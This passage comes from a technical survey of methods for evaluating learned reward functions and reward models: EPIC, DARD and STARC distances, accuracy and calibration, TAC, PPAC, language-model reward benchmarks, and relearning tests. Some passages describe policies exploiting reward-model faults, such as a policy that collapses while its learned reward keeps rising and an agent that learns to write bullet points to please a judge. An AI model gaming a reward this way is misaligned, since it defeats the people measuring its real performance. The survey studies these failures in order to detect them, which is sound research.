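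| Low to low | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Low to in range | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| In range to low | 0 | −4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| In range to in range | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without the canonical form, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.6, which gives a distance of 0.45. For the shaped copy, m is 1.5 for "low" and −2.5 for "in range", with an average of −0.5. The canonical reward for going from "low" to "in range" is 3 + 0.5 × (−2.5) − 1.5 − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.5, the same as for the original. The other rows match too, so ρ is 1 and the distance is 0.

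### What an EPIC distance predicts

Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on the regret, under the true reward R, of following the policy that is best under the learned reward:

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖₂ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a discount below 1. It also requires that, at every time step, no transition is more than K times as common under either reward's best policy as it is in D. If a best policy makes some transition 30% of the time at one step and that transition accounts for 0.1% of D, K must be at least 300. If D omits the transition altogether, there is no guarantee.

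The limit holds in any environment that meets these conditions, including untested ones. Gleave and colleagues illustrate why this matters with two rewards on a small grid. When every move succeeds, both rewards have the same best route, so training a policy on each would reveal no difference. When the agent sometimes slips, the best route under one of them detours to stay away from a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

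The limit on regret is loose, though. With γ = 0.99, K = 10 and ‖R‖₂ = 1, a distance of 0.01 allows a regret of 160, but a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a discounted return of only 100. The theorem guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but experiments are needed to show whether the distances that occur in practice are informative.

In the simplest experiment, an agent moves along a line towards the origin. The distance between a sparse reward and its shaped copy was less than 0.001 under EPIC, 0.56 under return correlation, and 0.58 under a third method, which uses gradient descent to search for the nearest equivalent reward. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies on the same rewards took over four hours.

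In a harder experiment, the agent had to get around a wall in a maze. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards by regression on reward labels, by preference comparisons, and by two versions of adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and a policy against each other. They measured each reward's distance from the true one in the training maze, then trained new policies on each reward, both in that maze and in one with the wall moved. They also included Mirage, a reward designed to make the measure fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

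| Reward | Distance, random runs | Distance, expert runs | Distance, mixed runs | Return, training maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, states | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
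| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, small distances went with good returns and large distances with bad ones, even in the new maze. But there are only four learned rewards, in two widely separated groups. Within the low-distance group, the preference reward produced a better policy in the new maze than the regression reward, despite being further from the true reward. Both policies also outperformed the one trained on the true reward there, which suggests that luck in training accounts for some of the differences. The experiment is good evidence that EPIC can identify a failed reward, but only weak evidence that it can rank two decent ones.

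Mirage shows how much the result depends on the data. Expert runs never go near the remote spot, so on those runs Mirage is practically identical to the true reward, yet policies trained on it fail completely. The mixed runs do reach the spot, because they switch at random between expert actions, which take the agent round the wall, and random actions, which take it off the expert's route. Ordinary test error also misses faults in situations that the data doesn't cover. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) describes reward models that have a low error on their data distribution but produce policies with large regret, mainly because optimising a policy changes which situations occur. For scoring, D should therefore cover the transitions that the target systems make.

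Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, but coverage can be too broad. Drawing states and next states independently fills the comparison with transitions that no agent could make.

### Keeping to transitions that can happen

EPIC evaluates rewards on such jumps even when D contains none, because its canonical form averages over random next states. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A neural network trained on real movements has no examples like this in its training data, so its output there could be anything.

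Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It replaces the canonical form with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is now a state that could really follow s, and S″ one that could follow s′. The potentials still cancel, and the correlation step is the same as in EPIC. Only the last term can still contain an impossible transition, since S″ follows s′ and may not be reachable from S′. Usually the two are close together, so the error is small.

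Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent heads for a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. One of their rewards is a shaped copy of the true reward that returns random noise on impossible transitions. Another was fit by regression on shuffled data, so its training data included the same kind of jumps that EPIC makes. The distances below come from runs with random actions.

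| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped, noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Regression, shuffled data | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

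In Bouncing Balls, EPIC places the regression reward almost as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward would be, though policies trained on the regression reward do well. Training on shuffled data cuts the distance from 0.690 to 0.014, which supports the explanation that impossible transitions cause the error. In Reacher, EPIC wrongly ranks the preference reward as closer to the true reward than the regression reward is, even though policies trained on the preference reward earn less than half as much as those trained on the regression reward. A Pearson distance with no correction for shaping barely distinguishes the learned rewards in either task.

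DARD gets that order right, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 don't indicate how much worse the second reward is. They also depend on the data. With expert runs, the distance for the regression reward in Reacher rises from 0.050 to 0.184, so an evaluator can compare DARD distances only if they come from the same data. For random runs, replacing the simulator with a learned transition model changed the results little.

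DARD did badly on the maze that Gleave and colleagues had used. On random runs, it measured a distance of 0.195 between a regression reward and the true reward, while EPIC measured 0.015. In that maze, one time step hardly changes the agent's distance from the goal, so all the transitions that DARD compares have nearly the same reward, and subtracting them leaves mostly the learned reward's noise. When Wulfe and colleagues made the time steps five times as long, the DARD distance fell to 0.016. They don't prove any limit on regret, and they recommend the method only where neighbouring transitions have clearly different rewards and the dynamics will stay much the same.

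### Limiting the loss from both sides

EPIC and DARD remove shaping but not S′-redistribution, which also leaves the policy ordering unchanged in a given environment. The standardised reward comparison (STARC) metrics of Skalse and colleagues remove both. Each metric canonicalises the two rewards, normalises them, and measures the distance between the results.

One way to canonicalise is to fix any policy π, such as choosing actions at random, compute its state values V under the reward in question, and replace the reward with

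c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ follows the environment's real dynamics. The right-hand side is exactly the advantage of action a under π. The evaluator then divides each canonical reward by its overall size, which removes the scale, and measures the distance between the results. If both steps use the ordinary Euclidean length, the distance runs from 0 for identical policy orderings to 2 for opposite ones.

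For the three treatments, the true values of 10, 9 and 1 average 6.67, so their advantages over a random choice are 3.33, 2.33 and −5.67. The learned values of 10, 2 and 8 have advantages of 3.33, −4.67 and 1.33. Dividing each list of advantages by its length, 6.98 and 5.89 respectively, and measuring the distance between the results gives 1.54. The table compares this learned reward with two others. Its last column shows how much true value an evaluator can lose at most by choosing whichever of two systems the learned reward scores higher, including when the two tie.

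| Learned values of fluids, vasopressor, nothing | ILE | STARC distance | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 2, 1 | 0 | 0.82 | 7 |
| 10, 2, 8 | 0 | 1.54 | 8.75 |

The best and worst policies differ by only 9, so the losses in the last two rows are severe. ILE does not detect them or the loss of 7 in the middle row, which again comes from mixed treatment. Under the learned reward, a hospital that gives fluids to one patient in nine and nothing to the rest ties with one that always gives the vasopressor, although the first is truly worth 2 and the second 9.

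Skalse and colleagues prove that the link between distance and loss holds in general. Let J be the expected return under the true reward and d the STARC distance. Whenever the learned reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d.

This limit covers every pair of policies, so it applies to scoring as well as training. For some such pair, the loss is at least L × (max J − min J) × d, so a large distance always means that the learned reward misranks some pair of policies badly. However, the systems that an evaluator wants to compare may not be that pair. The theorems guarantee only that positive constants U and L exist for a given environment and metric, so a distance of 0.1 does not translate directly into a percentage loss.

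Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC for providing neither an upper nor a lower limit on the loss. The disagreement about the upper limit is over what the loss should be measured against. Their appendix extends the original theorem, which covered only the best policies, by proving that EPIC does limit the loss between any two policies. That limit is proportional to the size of the true reward, ‖R‖₂, but they argue that the loss should be compared with max J − min J, the most that the choice of policy can change J.

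An invented example shows that the difference can matter. Suppose a power cut hits 1% of steps whatever the doctors do, has no lasting effect, and gives a reward of −1,000 under both the true and the learned reward. The true reward also gives 1 for treatment X and −1 for treatment Y, while the learned reward does the reverse, and the data contain both treatments equally often. The power cuts cause almost all the variation in both rewards, so the correlation is 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is 0.01, although the rewards rank the treatments in opposite order. In a STARC metric, the power cuts cancel because they affect all policies equally, and the distance is 2.

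Gleave and colleagues had already acknowledged that no distance can provide a lower limit on the loss for arbitrary environments. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies perform equally well and no mismatch causes a loss. STARC metrics avoid this problem because they are defined for one particular environment. If the dynamics change, the evaluator must recompute the distance, whereas EPIC was designed for cases in which the future dynamics are unknown.

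Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC metric with the same kind of norm. Summing absolute differences instead of squares raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. The choice of norm can matter far more, since one version of EPIC with different norms had a correlation of only 0.052. The experiment measured regret only for the best policies, so it tests the use of the rewards for training. The broader claim about all pairs of policies rests on the theorems.

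Larger environments require estimating the distance from samples, and the estimates can be poor. In Reacher, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the actual distance is 0. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed reward. These estimates rank the rewards correctly. Skalse and colleagues suspect that the method turns all sampling noise into extra distance, which would not affect rankings. But the error matters to anyone using the upper limit on the loss, because a perfect reward would look almost halfway to the opposite of the true one.

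### Standing in for the true reward

All these measures need a true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the makers of a benchmark could train a proxy on a large set of human data and measure other rewards against that. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the proxy, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one. Someone still has to establish that the proxy is within 0.05, which is feasible when the true reward exists but takes a lot of computation. When the true reward exists only in people's heads, the evaluator needs tests that don't require a known reward, such as checking predictions of human choices.

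Gleave and colleagues also propose computing the distances between rewards learned by different methods or from different data, then looking for clusters. They expect that larger clusters are more likely to be correct, since several methods arrived at a similar answer. This is reasonable if the methods fail in different ways, but rewards learned from the same judges can lie close together because those judges' blind spots affect all of them.

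## Testing a reward against human judgements

The usual way to check a learned reward against people's choices is to set some judgements aside before training and see how well the reward predicts them. This can show that a reward misrepresents what its judges prefer, but not that the judges are wrong.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the item the judge chose also has the higher reward. Guessing scores 50%, but the highest achievable accuracy is usually below 100%. If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and the true rewards of the items in every pair differ by 1, judges choose the better item 73% of the time, so even the true reward has an accuracy of 73%. Low accuracy can come from a bad reward, careless judges or closely matched pairs.

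Comparing several rewards on the same pairs removes some of this ambiguity. *DualEval* (2026) reports how often two reward models picked the language-model answer that people preferred. On 195 coding pairs, a proprietary model agreed with people 73.9% of the time and a public one 57.3%. On 200 miscellaneous pairs, the figures were 71.5% and 65.5%. With about 200 pairs, each figure has a standard error of roughly 3 points, so the coding gap is almost certainly real, but the 6-point gap on miscellaneous pairs could be due to chance.

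During training, a reward model scores only the current policy's outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore warns that its accuracy on a benchmark may be misleading if the benchmark's pairs consist of very different outputs.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between rewards. In the earlier example, fluids, a vasopressor and no treatment were truly worth 10, 9 and 1, and a learned reward gave them 10, 2 and 1. The learned reward puts the treatments in the right order, so it is as accurate on pairs of treatments as the true reward, but it misranks hospitals that mix treatments.

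### Calibration

A calibration check can detect that error. A reward is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often judges make each choice, so that options given an 80% chance of being chosen are chosen 80% of the time. If the true reward gap between fluids and the vasopressor is 1, judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model choose fluids 73% of the time, but the learned gap of 8 predicts 99.97%.

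The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and computes

ECE = Σ (share of pairs in the bin) × |average prediction − observed frequency|.

Suppose a reward gives one item in each of 60 pairs an 80% chance of being chosen, and judges choose that item in 48 of the pairs, or 80%. In each of 40 other pairs, it gives one item a 95% chance, but judges choose that item only 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06.

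The order in which a dataset lists two items can distort this calculation. If the preferred item always comes first, the first item wins 100% of the time in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026) therefore includes each pair in both orders, with opposite labels.

A low ECE is not enough by itself. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a predictor can reach zero by always giving the dataset's average. If every pair is included in both orders, that average is 50%, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated but useless. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is 0.25. A predictor that gives 80% and is right 80% of the time gets 0.16. If judges are noisy, even the true reward has a Brier score above zero. Opposite errors can also cancel within an ECE bin. If a reward gives 80% to two equally large groups of pairs whose true frequencies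 are 100% and 60%, the bin appears perfectly calibrated.

Calibration also depends on the reward's scale, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies. Doubling every reward turns a prediction of 73% into 88%. *WildReward* (2026) corrects the scale afterwards by fitting two numbers, a and b, in

confidence = sigmoid(a × difference in reward + b)

on half of the test pairs. On the other half, the ECE was below 3%. The fit changes the stated confidence but leaves the rewards themselves as they were, so it can't repair a wrong order.

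*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that accuracy and calibration improved together across three models. On the same benchmark, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.0% to 90.9%, while expected calibration error fell from 26.7% to 10.6% to 5.2%.

### Agreement on whole runs

In control tasks, judges usually compare whole runs of behaviour. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure agreement on such comparisons with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC):

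TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. TAC ranges from −1 for full disagreement to 1 for full agreement. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1.

The items can also be gambles over runs, which is useful because real policies have uncertain results. In an example from the same paper, a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes 10% of the time and otherwise drives safely has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car, while most people would rank the parked car higher. The three certain outcomes and the gamble form six pairs. The reward matches human judgement on five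 and contradicts it on one, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Without the gamble, TAC would be a perfect 1 and the test would miss that the crash penalty is too small. The penalty would have to exceed 90 for the reward to rank the parked car above the risky driver.

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change its TAC. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential shaping also leaves TAC unchanged if, and only if, the items in each pair share the same distribution of starting states. They worked mostly in Hungry-Thirsty, a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent can't eat while thirsty. There, TAC computed from 12 runs correlated highly with TAC computed from 1,200. They deliberately chose varied runs, from agents partly trained on different rewards, and 12 would probably be too few in a larger world.

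In a user study, 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the TAC scores. The "expert" ranking used to compute those scores came from the task's own performance measure, so the study shows how much TAC helps when the judgements contain no mistakes.

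A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used real judgements. One of its authors compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Eleven practitioners saw 15 of the pairs and tuned the reward's eight weights. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen TAC scores and 20% of the time if not. A one-sided test gives p = 0.042, but the groups had only six and five members. The 20% and its standard error are what would result if one practitioner's agents always landed on the pad and the other four's never did, so one more success in that group could have erased much of the difference.

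The same paper turns TAC into a training objective by replacing the count of agreements with a smooth function of the difference in return. A reward trained this way must be tested on new judgements, because a high TAC on the training pairs shows only that the optimisation worked.

### A chain of improving policies

*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) argues that pairwise agreement may not separate a good reward from a mediocre one. Its Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) uses five steps to build a longer ranking from pairs of preferred and rejected runs.

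1. Estimate Q(s, a), the expert's action values, from the preferred runs. The algorithm starts with a random policy and looks for values that favour the actions in the preferred runs over that policy's actions by as much as possible. It then shifts the policy towards actions with high values, and repeats.
2. Train a policy π₁ to imitate the rejected runs.
3. Improve this policy in small steps, with πₖ₊₁(a | s) proportional to πₖ(a | s) × exp(A(s, a)/α). Here A(s, a) is Q(s, a) minus its average under πₖ, and α controls the size of the step. Keep K policies spread evenly between the worst and the best.
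4. Run each of the K policies from the starting state of every pair, and rank them by their average return under the candidate reward.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the order of the chain, and average it over all pairs.

To see how the third step works, suppose a policy chooses equally between two actions whose Q-values differ by 1, and α is 1. Each step multiplies the odds of the better action by e, so its probability rises from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95%. The Spearman correlation is

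ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. With five policies, swapping two neighbours gives 0.9, and reversing the whole order gives −1.

PPAC doesn't require training a policy on the candidate reward, but it does require running the K policies, which is easy in a simulator and impossible with hospital records alone.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on DoorKey, a grid world in which an agent needs a key to reach its goal, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They altered the true reward in several ways.

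| Reward | DoorKey: TAC | DoorKey: PPAC | HalfCheetah: TAC | HalfCheetah: PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shaped | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

PPAC ranks the rewards in the expected order and treats the shaped copy as equal to the original. In HalfCheetah, an estimated STARC distance placed the shaped copy further from the true reward (0.67) than the reward with the small bonus (0.25), even though the estimate had access to the true reward.

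The comparison is an unfair test of TAC, however. In each task, all the preferred runs came from one agent and all the rejected runs from another, so the pairs effectively repeat a single comparison, and TAC was almost certain to be 1 or −1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using varied runs for this reason.

The last row shows a weakness in PPAC. A random reward has no connection to the task, so it ought to score about 0, not −0.93. But the chain follows a single path from worse behaviour to better, so a reward scores close to 1 if its returns happen to rise steadily along that path and close to −1 if they happen to fall steadily. If a chain led from doctors who never treat low blood pressure to doctors who treat it well, a reward for using vasopressors could get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high PPAC shows only that a reward is adequate within the range of the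 recorded runs.

The method also assumes that all the preferred runs come from one expert who is optimal under the true reward. In most preference data, the preferred run is only the better of two. The experiments don't test this assumption, because the preferred runs came from fully trained agents and the rejected ones from the same agents earlier in training.

Suppose instead that the preferred doctors start the right drug promptly but stop it too soon. The chain then moves towards both habits. If the bad habit spreads faster at first, the true values of four successive policies might be 0, −1, 2 and 4. The true reward ranks the first two policies in the opposite order to the chain, so its PPAC is 0.8. A reward that treats the doctors' early stopping as good gets a PPAC of 1, so the method would select it over the true reward. PPAC therefore suits tasks with a demonstrably excellent expert.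 For other tasks, a diverse set of judged pairs seems safer.

### Benchmarks for language models

Language-model developers mostly rely on accuracy, and they want to know whether it predicts how good a model will be after training on the reward. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to test this. PPE has two parts. The first contains 16,038 human choices between answers from 20 models, made by 6,120 users of the public voting site Chatbot Arena. The second contains 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, from tests in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check whether an answer is correct.

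The researchers then used nine reward models to train nine versions of the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, a reward model scored 16 answers, and the highest-scoring one became the "chosen" answer in a training pair. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Chatbot Arena users then compared the resulting models' answers blind, casting 12,190 votes. The nine versions scored between 1172 and 1216 on the site's scale, and the original model scored 1178. Four versions scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error.

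Accuracy on the human choices was the best predictor of these scores. Overall, the benchmark's correlation with them was 0.77. Using each reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories raised the correlation for accuracy to 0.80, perhaps because training exploits whatever a reward model judges worst. RewardBench, an older and widely used benchmark, correlated negatively with the scores. How well a reward model reproduced the users' ranking of the 20 original models had almost no correlation with the scores, so ranking whole systems well and being good for training may be different skills.

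Nine reward models is a small sample, though, so a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics on the same nine models, which tends to make the best metric's correlation look higher than it is.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested many more reward models. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users, which reduces the risk that a reward model has already trained on them. In five of the domains, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct answer among four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. This is harder than comparing pairs, because a reward model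 that judges 90% of pairs correctly would find the best of four only about 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, and the best in the published results averaged 84.1%.

In the sixth domain, called ties, every correct answer should outscore every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should exceed the spread among the correct answers. If someone asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score red and green about the same.

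To test the benchmark, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. With 16 answers per prompt, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers across seven tests. This is far stronger evidence than a test of nine reward models would be. Best-of-N selection is also close to scoring, since the reward model ranks existing answers and doesn't change the model that writes them.

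The result was different when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models for training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a language model repeatedly writes answers, gets scores from the reward model and is adjusted to raise them. Very low benchmark scores predicted worse results, but among reward models that matched the training setup, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models.

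A reward model usually starts as a copy of an existing language model, and the choice of that starting model was the most important part of that match. The model being trained was Tulu 3 8B SFT. Reward models built from Llama Instruct gave clearly worse results, even with top benchmark scores, although both families descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also hurt results, though less. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own language model. Evaluators who only score finished answers can use the high-scoring reward model as it is.

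*RewardEval* (2026), listed in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICLR, is the same work as *RewardBench 2*. Their abstracts match except for the benchmark's name, so the results of *RewardEval* do not independently confirm those of *RewardBench 2*.

### Why equal accuracy can lead to unequal policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, examined the link between accuracy and regret in a setting where they knew the true reward. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn played the true reward while the other nine played learned ones, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieved:

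(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)).

Here π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised for the learned reward, π* is the one optimised for the true reward, and J is the expected true reward. If these policies score 2, 5 and 6, the share is 0.75.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies of quite different quality. Randomly flipped labels are also a milder problem than a bias that judges share, because a policy can learn to exploit a shared bias.

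Suppose a learned reward's errors are independent noise added to the true reward, and that the noise and the true reward are normally distributed with equal variance. The accuracy is then 75%, and each extra point of learned reward brings half a point of true reward on average. More optimisation would therefore always increase the true reward, but by less than it increases the learned reward. This model can't explain why the true reward fell in some of the experiments as optimisation continued.

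A reward model can agree with human judgements on most pairs of answers and still be harmful if its errors are concentrated on the answers it scores highest. Suppose a reward model judges answers correctly except for 1 in 100, which are terrible but get the highest scores. Its accuracy on randomly drawn pairs is 98%. Yet best-of-16 selection picks a terrible answer 15% of the time, best-of-100 picks one 63% of the time, and a policy trained on the reward may learn to write nothing else. A second reward model with the same accuracy that errs only between nearly equal answers would do almost no harm. When used to score another system, the first reward model is dangerous only if that system often produces the terrible answers.

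Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was most informative for best-of-N selection when the test paired middling answers with poor ones, and for PPO, which pushes the policy further, when it paired good answers with middling ones. Taking the test answers from the model in training did not consistently help, although the warning about benchmark outputs suggests it would. Collecting five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlations slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

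Calibration error correlated only weakly with the outcome (0.17 and 0.06). This is unsurprising for best-of-N selection, because multiplying every reward by ten ruins the calibration but doesn't change which candidate is selected. Calibration could still be useful for flagging losses above a threshold.

### Checking the reasons behind a verdict

Some newer reward models are language models that write out an argument before they choose an answer, so evaluators can check the argument as well as the choice. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compares two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. They were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks: 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on the human choices in PPE. But a policy trained with Qwen3-14B as its judge kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising.

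The judges differed in the reasons they gave for their choices. Lai and colleagues give the example of a person whose presentation went badly. A judge may correctly choose the more sympathetic reply but justify the choice by its bullet points, and a policy trained on such judgements can learn to write bullet points. To measure how often judges choose correctly for the wrong reasons, Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro write a reference argument for each pair and checked whether the judge's argument identified the same decisive reasons. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B gave the wrong reasons for 40.0% of its correct choices, and RRM-32B for 59.0%. Their fidelity scores, the share of all pairs with both the right choice and the right reasons, were 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B.

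They then correlated both measures with the average performance of the trained policies.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 |
| PPE, human choices | 0.220 | 0.963 |

This large contrast rests on only seven reward models and depends heavily on one of them, RRM-32B. Without it, the published results for HelpSteer3 give correlations of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Accuracy did reasonably well among the six closely related Qwen3 models but missed the one severe failure, the case in which a developer most needs a warning. Fidelity can also be wrong. Further training of Qwen3-14B on correct choices alone lowered its fidelity from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the resulting policy scored slightly higher, at 59.4 against 59.1.

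Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference arguments and also decided whether a judge's arguments matched them, so the fidelity score may partly measure how much the judge reasons like Gemini-3-Pro. Lai and colleagues validated the model's verdicts against human annotators, but they concede that two different arguments can both be sound. A written argument also may not be what produced the choice, so a good argument is encouraging but doesn't prove that the judge would choose correctly if the bullet points moved to the other reply.

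### Judges who want different things

Measuring accuracy against pooled votes treats disagreement between people as noise. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers in which both are good in general but only one meets a particular user's stated needs. Human annotators rated the rejected answers 4.3 or higher out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but only about 1.5 for meeting those needs. The best reward model reached 75.9% accuracy in its best subject area. Part of the shortfall arose because the reward models had no information about the user in the main test. However, giving them the user's raw history made most of them less accurate. Using a separate model to first turn the history into a list of likely needs recovered the loss and often improved on the original accuracy.

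Across six reward models, accuracy on Ma and colleagues' benchmark had a rank correlation with downstream results of only 0.26 for best-of-N selection and 0.37 for PPO, although they present the benchmark as a faithful predictor of those results. A random ordering of six models would match or exceed these correlations about a third and a quarter of the time, respectively. Each model's accuracy is quite precise because it comes from roughly a thousand pairs, but that doesn't make up for having so few models. The benchmark is better evidence that a reward model can predict the majority's choices well and still give the wrong score to an answer that suits the person who asked.

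## Testing a reward by training a new policy on it

A learned reward can match judges' assessments of recorded behaviour and still train a new agent to behave badly, because an agent that searches for high reward may behave in ways that nobody recorded. To test for this directly, the evaluator freezes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it from scratch, and scores that policy by the true reward, or by human judgement if the true reward is unknown.

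*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) compares this test with the usual one. Many methods learn a reward and a policy together. The policy, which the paper calls the sampler, produces runs of behaviour. Judges compare the runs, the algorithm updates the reward, and the sampler trains on the new version. Researchers then mostly report how well the sampler performs.

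If the sampler starts to exploit a fault in the reward, its next runs expose the fault to the judges, whose choices correct it. A new policy, or relearner, trains on the final reward with no further corrections. It also starts from random behaviour, which the sampler may have stopped producing long ago. Someone who needs a policy only for the exact training environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward, but scoring other systems requires the reward itself.

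### Relearning failures

McKinney and colleagues ran the test in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is forward speed minus a cost for effort. A program that followed the Bradley-Terry model compared 2,000 pairs of short clips over 50 rounds. Between rounds, the sampler trained for 20,000 steps at the lowest setting and 160,000 at the highest, for totals of 1 million and 8 million steps. At each setting, the researchers learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each.

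With more training, the samplers improved but the relearners got worse, so an evaluator who looked only at the samplers would have chosen the rewards that were worst for training new policies.

The likely cause is the mix of data. A sampler that trains for longer between rounds soon produces mostly good runs, so the comparisons in the 8-million-step dataset mostly covered high-reward behaviour, while those in the 1-million-step dataset covered the whole range. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward overfitted to high-reward behaviour and gave poor guidance to a new policy. They did not test this by adding poor runs to the 8-million-step dataset, so it remains a hypothesis.

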